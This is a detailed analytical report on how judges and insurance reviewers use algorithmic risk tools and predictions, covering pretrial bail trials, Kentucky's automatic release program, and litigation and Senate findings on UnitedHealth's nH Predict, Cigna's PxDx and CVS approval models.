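Imai and colleagues found hints that the printout made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward high-risk men, with little effect on racial differences. The result for women is based on few cases. Among non-white women, the judge set cash bail for 17 of 81 (21%) without the printout and 6 of 73 (8%) with it. For white women, the rate was about 21% with or without it.

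Raji and Liu object that the trial had only one judge, who saw the tool's advice in half of the cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently may ignore advice that is often missing, and might respond more if it came with every case. The judge could also learn from the printouts which kinds of defendants the tool rates as risky, and use that knowledge in cases without a printout. That would make decisions in the two groups more alike and hide some of the tool's effect. The trial is therefore good evidence about showing a tool to this judge half the time, but weaker evidence about using one routinely in bail hearings.

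Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the tool would have done without the judge. No defendant in the trial had bail set by the tool alone, so they could only calculate a range for its errors. Even so, the tool would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. Its total errors were also significantly higher when the researchers counted new violent arrests. They also tried a large language model in place of the judge, and it did worse than the judge.

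### Why the results seem to conflict

The tool did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but worse than the judge in Dane County. The main reason is probably that the studies handled leniency differently. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's recommendations without adjustment, and these were much harsher than the judge's decisions, with cash bail for 36% of defendants compared with the judge's 25%.

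If we simply count errors, a tool this harsh can do worse than a judge who chooses at random, even if the tool never misses a violent defendant. About 5% of the defendants in the trial had a new violent arrest. Suppose that 5 of 100 defendants would have one if released, and that the tool recommends cash bail for 36 people, including all 5. It would make 31 errors, all of them needless bail. A judge who chose 25 people for cash bail by lottery would catch only one or two of the 5, but she would make 27.5 errors on average. Releasing all 100 defendants would result in only 5 errors.

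This happens because the count gives a needless cash bail the same weight as a violent crime. If a violent crime counted ten times as much, the tool's total would still be 31, but the lottery's would rise to about 61. Imai and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that the tool's recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a court puts great weight on preventing new crimes.

Leniency matters less for missed hearings, which are more common. In the updated data, 18% of defendants missed court. Among 100 defendants, a tool that recommended cash bail for 36, including all 18 who would miss court, would make 18 errors, while the lottery would make 34. The quality of the predictions therefore matters more for this outcome. Ben-Michael and colleagues report in their introduction that the tool did significantly worse than the judge on missed hearings too, which leniency alone may not explain.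 A better test would have the tool recommend cash bail for only the riskiest 25% of the Dane County defendants and then compare it with the judge again.

The way Angelova and colleagues weighted different outcomes does not seem to explain the conflict. They found much the same result when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only new violent arrests. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool, compared with 90% before.

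Other differences could matter more. The mid-Atlantic city developed its tool using its own defendants and updated it several times, while the Public Safety Assessment uses the same points everywhere. The outcomes in the two studies also differed, since some people in Dane County paid their cash bail and went home. The Dane County judge heard more than the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who generally decided from a written report before the hearing, with the prosecutor almost never there. The Dane County trial also had only one judge, who may have been unusually good, like the 10% of judges who beat the tool in the other city.

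The studies suggest that a simple tool can rank defendants at least as well as a typical judge, but that the recommendations based on that ranking may be too harsh. Showing judges the advice does not reliably combine the strengths of judge and tool. Replacing judges with the tool would therefore be a bad idea in a court whose matrix turns the ranking into harsh recommendations, even if the tool predicted better than the judges.

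### Is the comparison fair?

All of these studies judge a bail decision partly by whether the defendant is arrested again, and arrests depend on what the police do. If the police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behavior. They will have higher risk scores and will seem to fail more often on release. Measuring success by later arrests may therefore favor the tool over a judge who makes allowances for policing. Missed hearings depend less on patrols, and most judges did worse than the tool on those too. But that result doesn't show that the scores are unaffected by policing, because past arrests and convictions still raise them.

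A score can also be equally accurate for two groups but affect them very differently. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people labeled high risk and 20% of those labeled low risk are arrested again. Group A has 50 high-risk and 50 low-risk members, while group B has 20 high-risk and 80 low-risk members.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| No new arrest | 60 | 72 |
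| No new arrest, but labeled high risk | 20 | 8 |
| **Share of harmless people labeled high risk** | **33%** | **11%** |

The label means the same thing in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is three times as likely to get the bad label. Choosing different points generally cannot satisfy both ideas of fairness when the groups have different arrest rates. Imai and colleagues observe that the long dispute over racial bias in COMPAS, another risk tool, has mostly been about scores like these rather than the decisions judges make with them.

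Judges' decisions can be less fair than the tool's. Angelova and colleagues estimated how differently judges treated white and non-white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. For about two thirds of judges, this racial gap was at least as large as the tool's would have been. Judges who predicted well also tended to have smaller gaps.

A more basic complaint is that risk scores leave out the harm of jail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) cites research showing that pretrial detention makes a conviction more likely and reduces later formal employment. Defenders can reply that a forecast of missed hearings doesn't have to include this harm, because officials can weigh it when they decide how much risk justifies detention. That is a good answer if officials do weigh it.

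A risk score predicts misconduct, but not whether bail would prevent it. Imai and colleagues distinguish people who would behave well whatever the judge decides, people who would misbehave whatever the judge decides, and people who would misbehave only if released without bail. Bail prevents misconduct only in the last group. A risk score can't separate that group from people who would misbehave anyway, and Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of a correct decision has the same limitation.

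Judges, like algorithms, generalize from other people's behavior. When the less skilled judges became stricter after hearing about a stranger's violent crime, they weren't treating defendants as individuals. So the objection that nobody should be jailed because of what people with similar records did is a weaker reason to prefer judges than it seems. It is a stronger argument against detention based on prediction, whether a judge or an algorithm makes the prediction.

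A judge may also release someone for a good reason unrelated to risk, such as the needs of the defendant's children, and this would look like poor prediction in the data. Angelova and colleagues answer that the law in the city they studied lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and that the results were similar across defendants of different races, ages, education levels and charges. Those comparisons can't reveal a purpose that the records don't capture. The objection is also stronger where the law lets judges consider more than the risk of misconduct.

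### Release without a judge

A court can also use a risk score to release low-risk people without asking a judge at all. Kentucky began doing this in 2013 and required it statewide from January 2017, under a program called Administrative Release. Under the 2017 rules, defendants had to meet three conditions:

- The arrest was an ordinary one, rather than, for example, an arrest for violating the terms of an earlier release.
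- All charges were on a list of nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors, such as shoplifting or driving without insurance.
- The defendant's combined score on the Public Safety Assessment was below 8, on a scale from 2 to 12.

About 21% of cases qualified, and those defendants went home on a promise to return. Everyone else went to a judge as before, and the young man in the bail example would probably have done so too. Albright describes someone under 23 with a recent missed hearing and a jail sentence for an earlier misdemeanor, who scores 8 and just fails to qualify. The young man has no such sentence, but his pending charge is likely to count for at least as much.

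Albright compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the same counties before and after the program began. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, any extra change among eligible defendants is due to the program. She found no sign that arrests increased or that officials manipulated who qualified.

| Outcome for eligible defendants | Before the program | Change |
|---|---|---|
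| Release on recognizance | 19.8% | +50.5 points |
| Money bail | 32.9% | −20.6 points |
| Out of jail within a day | 76.6% | +13.7 points |
| Missed court | 10.7% | +3.3 points |
| New arrest before trial | 8.4% | +0.7 points (not significant) |

Total time in jail fell by about 42%, or roughly 21 hours for the average eligible defendant. For each additional missed hearing, eligible defendants as a group spent 26 fewer days in jail. Whether that is better overall depends on how bad a missed hearing is, but 26 days is a long time in jail to prevent one missed hearing in a shoplifting case. The effect on new arrests is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so a modest increase is possible.

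Most of the effect on misconduct came from ending money bail, which had usually been a few hundred dollars. Because they no longer had to pay, 47% of the defendants affected got out within a day, 12% missed court, and 4.6% were arrested again, though the arrest result depends on the method. Replacing unsecured bail, which defendants owe only if they misbehave, made almost no difference to their behavior.

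Albright thinks money bail works partly by deterring misconduct, since people who have paid want their money back. That complicates studies that assume judges affect misconduct only by keeping people in jail, as Angelova and colleagues largely do. But the weaker judges in the city they study set money bail more often, so accounting for deterrence would probably make those judges look even worse.

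Kentucky judges could recognize safer defendants even within a group that the tool already considered low risk. Before the program, they released about a fifth of eligible defendants on recognizance, and those people were only about half as likely to miss court as the ones who later went free because of the program. The judges' mistake was to set stricter conditions for most of the others, 93.5% of whom would have come to court without them.

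Automatic release had a much larger effect than Kentucky's earlier recommendation against money bail, which judges could override. It is also safer than automatic detention would be, because although the rule can release someone it shouldn't, it can't jail anyone, and a person it wrongly excludes still gets a judge's decision. Because everyone who qualifies is released, the court also learns how all of them behave, so selective labels are no longer a problem for that group.

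The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy (2020), a group that favors bail reform, reports that the state's supreme court expanded the program in April 2020 to reduce the spread of COVID-19. The group argues from court data that public safety did not suffer in those months. This is weak evidence for a wider program in ordinary times because the pandemic changed so much about policing and the courts, and Albright's results cover only minor charges.

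Automatic release could make things worse for defendants who don't qualify. A judge who knows that low-risk defendants have already been released might assume that anyone still in front of her is dangerous. Albright looked for this in Kentucky and found no evidence that judges became harsher toward ineligible defendants.

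## Do insurance reviewers check what the software recommends?

Researchers know much less about insurance reviewers than about judges. Courts keep records that outsiders can study, while insurers treat most of theirs as confidential. The experiments in earlier sections tested students, pilots, radiologists, hotline screeners and a judge, but no insurance reviewers. The closest equivalent is one insurer's trial of its own software, which a Senate inquiry revealed. Most of the other evidence comes from leaked documents and from lawsuits that have not reached trial.

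The evidence answers this question only in part. Cigna's doctors seem to have signed large numbers of denials without opening the patients' files. UnitedHealth says its physicians decide every denial themselves, and no court has found otherwise. But a prediction can lead to a denial even if the physician who signs the denial never looks at the prediction.

### How nH Predict puts a date in the file

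nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages care after a hospital stay for several Medicare Advantage insurers. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020. The tool takes account of a patient's cognition, mobility and ability to perform daily activities, according to a company statement in Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. It then compares her with earlier patients, about six million of them according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of insurers. Its report estimates how long she will stay in the nursing home, how much therapy she will have, how far she will recover, what help she will need afterwards and how likely she is to return to the hospital.

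UnitedHealth's most detailed account of how its staff use these estimates is in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a brief that argues against handing over documents. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows each patient through the stay, using nH Predict to plan the discharge and to help set the date of the next review. On that date, the coordinator collects the nursing home's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Only medical directors may deny care, and UnitedHealth states that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

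Suppose the tool predicts 16 days for the woman with the broken hip, so her coordinator schedules a review for day 16. The physician reads her records, concludes that she no longer needs daily skilled care, and ends the coverage. Payment stops on the day the software predicted, although the physician may never have seen the prediction. If the coordinator had scheduled the review for day 20, the same physician applying the same criteria might have ended coverage four days later.

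When coverage ends about when the software predicted, it is hard to tell how carefully a reviewer checked the prediction. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient for whom nH Predict projected 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. A reviewer who simply followed the projection would produce that result, but so would a careful reviewer who used the projection to schedule the review. The patient entered the nursing home on June 3, 2019, four weeks before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans by the company's account, so the case is evidence about naviHealth but apparently not about how UnitedHealth treated its own members.

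The two sides also disagree about whether the tool influenced who got into a nursing home. According to notes in a January 2022 presentation about naviHealth, the coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in the hospital. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they suggested that the algorithm decided admissions, and it is unclear who wrote them. In its 2026 brief, UnitedHealth says that physicians have never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorization, and that coordinators have not used it for any part of those reviews since May 2023.

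The second statement suggests that coordinators did use the tool for some part of them before then, which is compatible with the first statement. A coordinator who consulted the tool before approving a request or referring it to a physician could have affected which patients the physician considered denying, even if the physician did not rely on the tool.

### A target of 1%

The strongest reported evidence of pressure on the coordinators comes from their performance targets. The health news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that UnitedHealth had pushed employees to follow the algorithm. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's summary of the internal documents, naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. These are reports about documents, and no court has yet made a finding on them.

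One percent of a 16.6-day stay is about four hours, so the target presumably applied to a whole caseload rather than to each patient. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients with predicted stays of 16.6 days each, or 332 days in all. A 1% target lets her exceed that total by about three days. If one patient catches pneumonia and needs 10 extra days, she can meet the target only if the other 19 stays total about seven days less than predicted.

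A coordinator in this position might think nH Predict is a poor guide and follow it anyway. She would be responding to her employer rather than trusting the machine, so this would not be automation bias. Teaching her about the tool's errors would help little, since she may already know about them.

UnitedHealth agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. It resisted producing coordinators' performance measures, arguing that coordinators do not deny care. But coordinators determine which cases reach a physician. Suppose they refer 100 patients and physicians deny further coverage to 60. If a target leads coordinators to refer another 50 patients whose cases are more borderline, and physicians deny 15 of those, denials rise from 60 to 75 even though the physicians have not changed their standards or seen a target.

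The coordinators' role is especially important because they far outnumber the medical directors. UnitedHealth reports that naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators working on continuing stays, another 460 on prior authorization, and about 122 medical directors. The brief doesn't give the number of cases each physician decides, so we can't judge whether each physician has time to read the charts.

### What the Lokken lawsuit can settle

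Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other members or their families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, on behalf of everyone whose benefits the company had allegedly denied using an algorithm called nH Predict. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Stay Discovery* (2024), they accuse the company of using the algorithm to decide claims "without regard for those patients' actual medical needs." UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes any decisions.

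The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from this lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. The figure also doesn't measure the accuracy of the software's predictions. UnitedHealth says physicians made the denials, and an appeal may succeed because the patient has sent in records that the first physician did not have.

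The court will probably not decide how many denials were wrong. On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. According to the summary of the ruling in UnitedHealth's *Letter from Defendants* (2025), some of those claims would have required the court to evaluate whether a denial, or the use of nH Predict to make it, was reasonable. Tunheim let two claims continue, for breach of contract and of the implied duty to deal fairly under a contract. Both depend on what UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents, which say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions.

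Either side could therefore win whether or not patients needed more care. The court may also have to decide what counts as a decision by a physician. A physician who signs a denial after reading only a coordinator's notes has in one sense made the decision, but members who read the plan's promise may reasonably have expected more.

To support their claim for damages, the plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members would not have paid the same premiums if they had known that software would replace the promised human review. On September 1, 2026, the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defense based on the "filed rate" doctrine, which generally bars courts from second-guessing a price that a company has filed with its regulator.

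The most useful ruling so far for anyone studying deference is the *Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026), dated March 9, on which documents UnitedHealth must hand over. They include:

- policies and training for reviewing nursing-home stays, going back to January 2017
- documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether it was meant to supplant physicians' decisions
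- projected savings on post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) from buying naviHealth
- evaluations and pay of care coordinators and medical directors
- the work of the company's internal AI Review Board

The court rejected UnitedHealth's attempt to exclude everything from before July 2019, reasoning that a change in practice when the company began using the tool would be relevant. But it did not require the company to produce the tool's data, rules or source code. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how managers told staff to use the predictions, but they will have more trouble learning how accurate the predictions were. The court also put off deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, so the order is not a finding against the company.

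A decision on that question is at least a year away. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for a class action and set about December 6, 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. On September 1, the court gave the plaintiffs another month, until October 14, to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026), so the later dates may have moved too.

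### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The dispute over PxDx, Cigna's system for finding claims whose diagnosis doesn't justify the procedure, is about whether anyone read the files. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that the company's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

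At an average of 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months. Doctors would also average 1.2 seconds if they signed denials in batches, taking a minute over each batch of 50, so the average doesn't show that a doctor glanced at every file.

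Cigna responds that PxDx is a simple sorting technology, not artificial intelligence. It also points out that it applies the system to common, inexpensive tests that patients have already had, so a denial does not stop anyone from getting care. Both points are fair, though a patient may still get the bill. Neither contradicts the claim that doctors signed denials without reading the files.

Cigna's description suggests why it might see little value in having doctors read the files. When the software finds a mismatch, the file will usually confirm it. A doctor's review would help mainly when the claim has the wrong code or the patient has an unusual reason for the test. Finding those few cases requires opening many files, so a doctor who signs 50 denials in a minute will miss them.

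Psychology therefore explains little about PxDx. People can show automation bias only when they have a realistic chance to use contrary information, and a doctor with 1.2 seconds has none. If ProPublica's figure is right, the doctors agreed with the software because of how Cigna organized the work.

Cigna's members have sued in California over the system. Their complaint alleges that doctors denied insurance claims at about one per second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Hoff (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360 that on October 30, 2026, the members asked a federal court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, arguing that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. Approval would let the court decide the members' legal claims together, but it would not establish that those claims are true. A uniform review process may make approval easier, because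 a class action needs questions that every member shares. UnitedHealth, by contrast, says that its physicians consider each patient individually.

### What the Senate staff found

The Senate subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. The majority's staff, under Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote the subcommittee's report, in which they argue against the insurers. But they quote the companies' internal documents at length and include some of their replies, so readers can use the evidence even if they disagree with the conclusions.

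Two of UnitedHealthcare's tools are easy to confuse because the same committee discussed both in April 2021. The first, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, directs a nurse or doctor to the important evidence in a patient's file. In internal tests, it shortened a review by six to ten minutes. When committee members asked whether it might introduce bias, they were told that the clinician was responsible for verifying that "the primary evidence is acceptable." According to the minutes, the tool is never a valid basis for approving or denying a case.

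Saving six to ten minutes is harmless if a reviewer used to spend that time looking for the right page of a long chart, but if she spent it reading the rest of the chart, she may now miss something important. The Senate subcommittee gives no figure for how long a review took before, so one can't tell whether reviewers went from 30 minutes to 22 or from 12 to 4. Checking the evidence that the tool selects would catch a misread page, but not the two flights of stairs mentioned on a page that the tool passed over.

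The second tool, the HCE Auto Authorization Model, separated requests that UnitedHealthcare could approve automatically from those it set aside for its review team. It considered how often the company already denied a service, the service's potential for fraud or waste, and how much automatic approval would save in labor costs. Early tests produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate," meaning more denials. According to the minutes, the increase had been validated because reviewers found evidence, missed in the original review, against requests. The subcommittee notes that clinicians still made the denials.

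Reviewers' denial rate can rise without their becoming stricter. Suppose they receive 1,000 requests and deny 100. The insurer then has software approve 600 easy requests, and the reviewers deny the same 100 people from the remaining 400. Their denial rate rises from 10% to 25%, although no patient's result has changed. In UnitedHealthcare's tests, however, the evidence that the original review had missed suggests that at least some decisions did change.

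If the minutes are right, the first reviewers made errors and the new process corrected them, as a good decision aid should. But checking only the new denials is a one-sided test. Suppose reviewers turn 30 approvals into denials, and all 30 charts contain evidence against the request. A search of the charts of the 100 people denied in the first place might still find 20 with overlooked evidence in their favor. The minutes quoted in the report don't mention such a search. A tool that mainly points out reasons to deny could pass the check on new denials every time and still make the decisions worse overall.

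In May 2021 the committee tentatively approved the model. Its members were worried about the cost of sending more cases for manual review in the Medicare Advantage division. They planned to reconsider later whether some of the automatic decisions should go to people instead.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose steeply in the same period, from 10.9% of prior authorization requests in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For nursing homes that provide skilled care, the rate rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022. The company's denial rate for all types of care hardly changed between 2019 and 2022, going from 7.3% to 7.6%.

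These figures justify an investigation, but they can't show that reviewers deferred to a machine. While UnitedHealthcare was testing its tools, it was also moving this work to naviHealth, and Medicare had temporarily relaxed some admission rules because of the pandemic. The figures also concern admissions, whereas UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a tool for managing stays already under way. The Senate subcommittee says the data are troubling whether the decisions resulted from predictive technology or human discretion.

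Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat the most seriously ill patients and cost the most, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. During that time, the company held training sessions that stressed the expense of these hospitals and taught reviewers ways to explain denials. The subcommittee found no evidence showing how much Humana used predictive technology to deny requests, so this training alone may have raised denials. However, the starting rate was probably unusually low because Humana had relaxed some requirements during the pandemic.

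At CVS, the software influenced which requests people saw. One program suggested that the company concentrate on requests with "a significant probability to be denied." Reviewers could also see what the software recommended, though CVS says it did not tell them to read those notes or base their decisions on them. But research on anchoring suggests that people can be influenced by a number in front of them without being told to use it.

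### Five reasons to agree

A reviewer's decision could match the software's because of automation bias, an order or target, too little time, a file that software has already selected, or a correct recommendation. These causes can occur together, and the decision records would look much the same for each. Telling them apart requires changing one while keeping the others fixed.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
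|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reviewers accept a deliberately wrong recommendation that the chart contradicts, even with enough time and no target |
| Orders and targets | Decisions change when the employer changes the target but leaves the software alone |
| Too little time | The same reviewers disagree with the software more often when they have fewer cases |
| A file selected by software | Reviewers decide differently when they have the whole chart, although nobody shows them a recommendation in either case |
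| Correct recommendation | Independent physicians reach the same answer from the whole chart without seeing the recommendation |

The evidence is strongest for selection, because insurers openly say that software approves the easy requests and leaves the rest to people. Time pressure is the most likely explanation for PxDx. Targets are a plausible explanation at naviHealth, depending on what the personnel records show. According to UnitedHealthcare's minutes, its new denials were correct, but outsiders can't check this. None of the three cases provides direct evidence of automation bias in claims reviewers. The experiments on other people make it likely that reviewers are susceptible too, but an insurer that sets a strict target or allows only a second per file would get nearly the same decisions even if they weren't.

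Researchers could use the documents in the Lokken case to separate some of these causes. If naviHealth tightened its target in 2023, for instance, they could check whether coordinators began referring patients to physicians earlier. They would need to compare these patients with another insurer's patients or with another type of care, because Medicare changed its own rules around the same time.

Coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews, so stays would tend to end on the predicted day even if reviewers ignored the prediction. A match between the two dates therefore doesn't show that reviewers defer to the tool. An insurer could measure the effect of scheduling by randomly delaying some reviews by a few days. If coverage regularly ended later for those patients as well, the review date would be determining part of the outcome. To test whether the prediction itself affects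 decisions, the insurer could separately hide it from some coordinators while keeping the review dates the same.

Measuring how often the recommendations are right requires cases that nobody appealed. UnitedHealth says it offered the plaintiffs the records of a statistically valid random sample of class members, mainly to help them identify the staff involved, and that the plaintiffs never responded. Independent physicians could use such a sample to judge whether each patient still needed skilled care on the day coverage ended, which would be far more informative than the 90% figure. Because the class includes only people who were denied benefits, the physicians would also need some approved cases mixed in, without knowing which were which.

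Appeals may become even less useful as evidence if insurers learn to predict them. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed, so that staff could act earlier. The group's stated goal was to make the correct decision early in the process, which would be good if it applied to every patient. But suppose an insurer wrongly denies care to 100 patients, 10 of whom would appeal. If it corrected only those 10 denials, it would have no successful appeals, and the other 90 patients would still lose care they were entitled to.

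## Can automated claims decisions be trusted?

Software that approves claims is easier to trust than software that denies them. An insurer loses money when its software wrongly approves a claim, so it has a motive to find the mistake, and it has the records to do so. A wrongful denial deprives a patient of care and may never be discovered unless the patient appeals. But an insurer that automates only approvals still chooses which requests the software can approve, and internal documents show that CVS considered what each mistake would cost the company when making that choice.

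### The case for automatic approval

Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and denied only 6.4% of the requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*. If a person spent ten minutes on each fully approved request, the reviews would take nearly 8 million hours.

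Waiting can also harm patients. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. The woman with the broken hip would spend those days in the hospital, where many plans charge members by the day. Healthcare Dive adds that longer hospital stays can raise the risk of infection, and that patients who start rehabilitation late may need more care afterwards. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite a research review by Jacob Murphy and colleagues that associated such delays with measurable harm.

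Mello and colleagues cite evidence that many claim denials were wrong, whether a human reviewer or a simple program made them. They describe claims staff who often lack clinical training and work under extreme time pressure, so software doesn't have to be very good to match them. But they also report that there is little concrete evidence of how well these tools perform, and that many insurers don't document their models' accuracy. The case for automatic approval depends more on the argument that an instant approval saves time and loses nothing if a reviewer would have approved the request anyway than on measured accuracy.

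### Who bears each mistake

A wrong approval costs the insurer the price of the care, and its members and taxpayers eventually share that cost. It can also harm the patient, because an unnecessary spinal implant carries the same surgical risks as a necessary one, though the patient's own doctor has at least recommended the surgery. An insurer can find these mistakes by having physicians review the charts for a random sample of automatic approvals, and it has a financial reason to do so.

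A wrong denial harms the patient, her family, and the hospital that can't free the bed. An insurer could check a sample of its denials for errors, but every mistake it found would cost it money. In practice, these errors are discovered mainly when patients appeal, which few of them do.

Approval-only software can still put some patients at a disadvantage, even though it never denies a request, because it determines which requests need a person's approval. Kentucky's automatic release program had a similar design, since its rule could only release people and everyone else still saw a judge. Suppose two hospitals each send an insurer 1,000 requests that all deserve approval, and the insurer's reviewers wrongly deny 5% of the requests they see. The first hospital keeps tidy electronic records, so the software approves 800 of its requests and reviewers wrongly deny 10 of the other 200. The second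 hospital's records are patchy, so the software approves only 400 and reviewers wrongly deny 30 of the other 600. The second hospital's patients are three times as likely to be denied care they need, although the reviewers' error rate is the same for both hospitals.

Mello and colleagues give a reason to expect such differences. Medical records often leave out a patient's circumstances outside the hospital, such as whether anyone can help at home, and tools that rely on these records may perform worst for historically marginalized patients. Albright found no sign that Kentucky's judges became harsher toward the defendants whose cases they still decided. It is unknown whether insurance reviewers become harsher when judging the claims left to them.

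### What CVS counted as a mistake

In November 2019, CVS staff presented a model that predicted whether the company would approve a request for inpatient care. They tested it on past Medicare Advantage requests at two settings, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

| | "Maximize savings" | "Maximize auto-approvals" |
|---|---|---|
| When the model approves | Expected savings on review exceed the expected cost of mistakes | It continues until the two are equal |
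| "Mistake" rate | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Net result for CVS | Gain of about $3.6 million | Loss of more than $400,000 |

A "mistake" here meant approving a request that CVS's staff thought the company should deny. The small difference between the two rates added more than $8 million in medical costs across nearly half a million requests. Mistakes were far more common for care after a hospital stay (5.2%) than for hospital admissions (0.5%). In a presentation the following month, staff suggested automatically approving 12.2% of Medicare Advantage requests overall but only 2.0% of those for care after a hospital stay.

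CVS used the models to gather and analyze data, and did not use them to decide admissions in the years the subcommittee studied. The company began using a version in May 2023, for nursing facilities only. It told the subcommittee that it had kept trying to approve more cases automatically.

CVS's figures from October 2022 suggest why it would be cautious. Let *s* be what the insurer saves by skipping a review, *q* the probability that a reviewer would have denied the request, and *M* what the insurer pays if it approves the care. Automatic approval saves the insurer money only if

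s > q × M.

CVS estimated that automating up to 174,000 reviews of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million, or about $76 each. It also estimated that 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. On those figures, automatic approval pays only when the chance of a denial is below

76 / 11,000 ≈ 0.7%.

The 2019 test implies a much lower cost per mistake, about $2,700, which would raise the cutoff to nearly 3%. Either way, a request with a 95% chance of approval would go to a reviewer. The calculation omits the patient's wait and the chance that the reviewer will wrongly deny the request.

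By the end of 2022, CVS was automatically approving 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for procedures but only 11% of decisions on facility admissions and length of stay. The gap is consistent with a wish to save money, but it is equally consistent with requests for post-acute care being harder to judge. If they are, software that passes them to people does what critics of automation ask for. A separate decision is harder to defend on medical grounds. In March 2022, CVS set aside a plan to require prior authorization less often because the effect on savings was "too large to move forward."

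### What overturned denials prove

The best public evidence on wrong denials is *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 Medicare Advantage organizations, which together had 86% of the program's members. These insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those.

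Like the 90% figure in the Lokken lawsuit, the 95% describes only the denials that patients appealed. Of 1,000 requests, insurers denied 120. Patients appealed about 22 of those denials and won 20 or 21 times, so known reversals are about 17% of all denials. Patients didn't appeal the other 98 or so, and the data don't show how many of those were wrong.

Very different numbers of wrong denials would produce the same 95% overturn rate. Perhaps 21 of the 120 denials were wrong, and all 21 of those patients appealed, along with one whose denial was right. Or perhaps 114 were wrong, and the 22 patients who appealed were a random selection. The true number probably lies between these, because patients and hospitals have more reason to appeal when their case is strong, but some people with strong cases are too ill or too confused by the process to try.

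A reversal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer made an error, since the appeal may have supplied new records. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from paperwork problems, such as a doctor submitting incorrect information. Such a denial is still a failure of the process, even if nobody misjudged the evidence, because the patient had to wait for care she was entitled to.

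At a January 2023 meeting, UnitedHealthcare employees had already noted a high rate of successful appeals for post-acute care, and one of them described how naviHealth's checklist for collecting information made incomplete requests less likely. Yet in June 2024 the company reversed 99.7% of appealed nursing-facility denials. Either the checklist did not fix the problem of incomplete requests, or they were never the main cause of the reversals.

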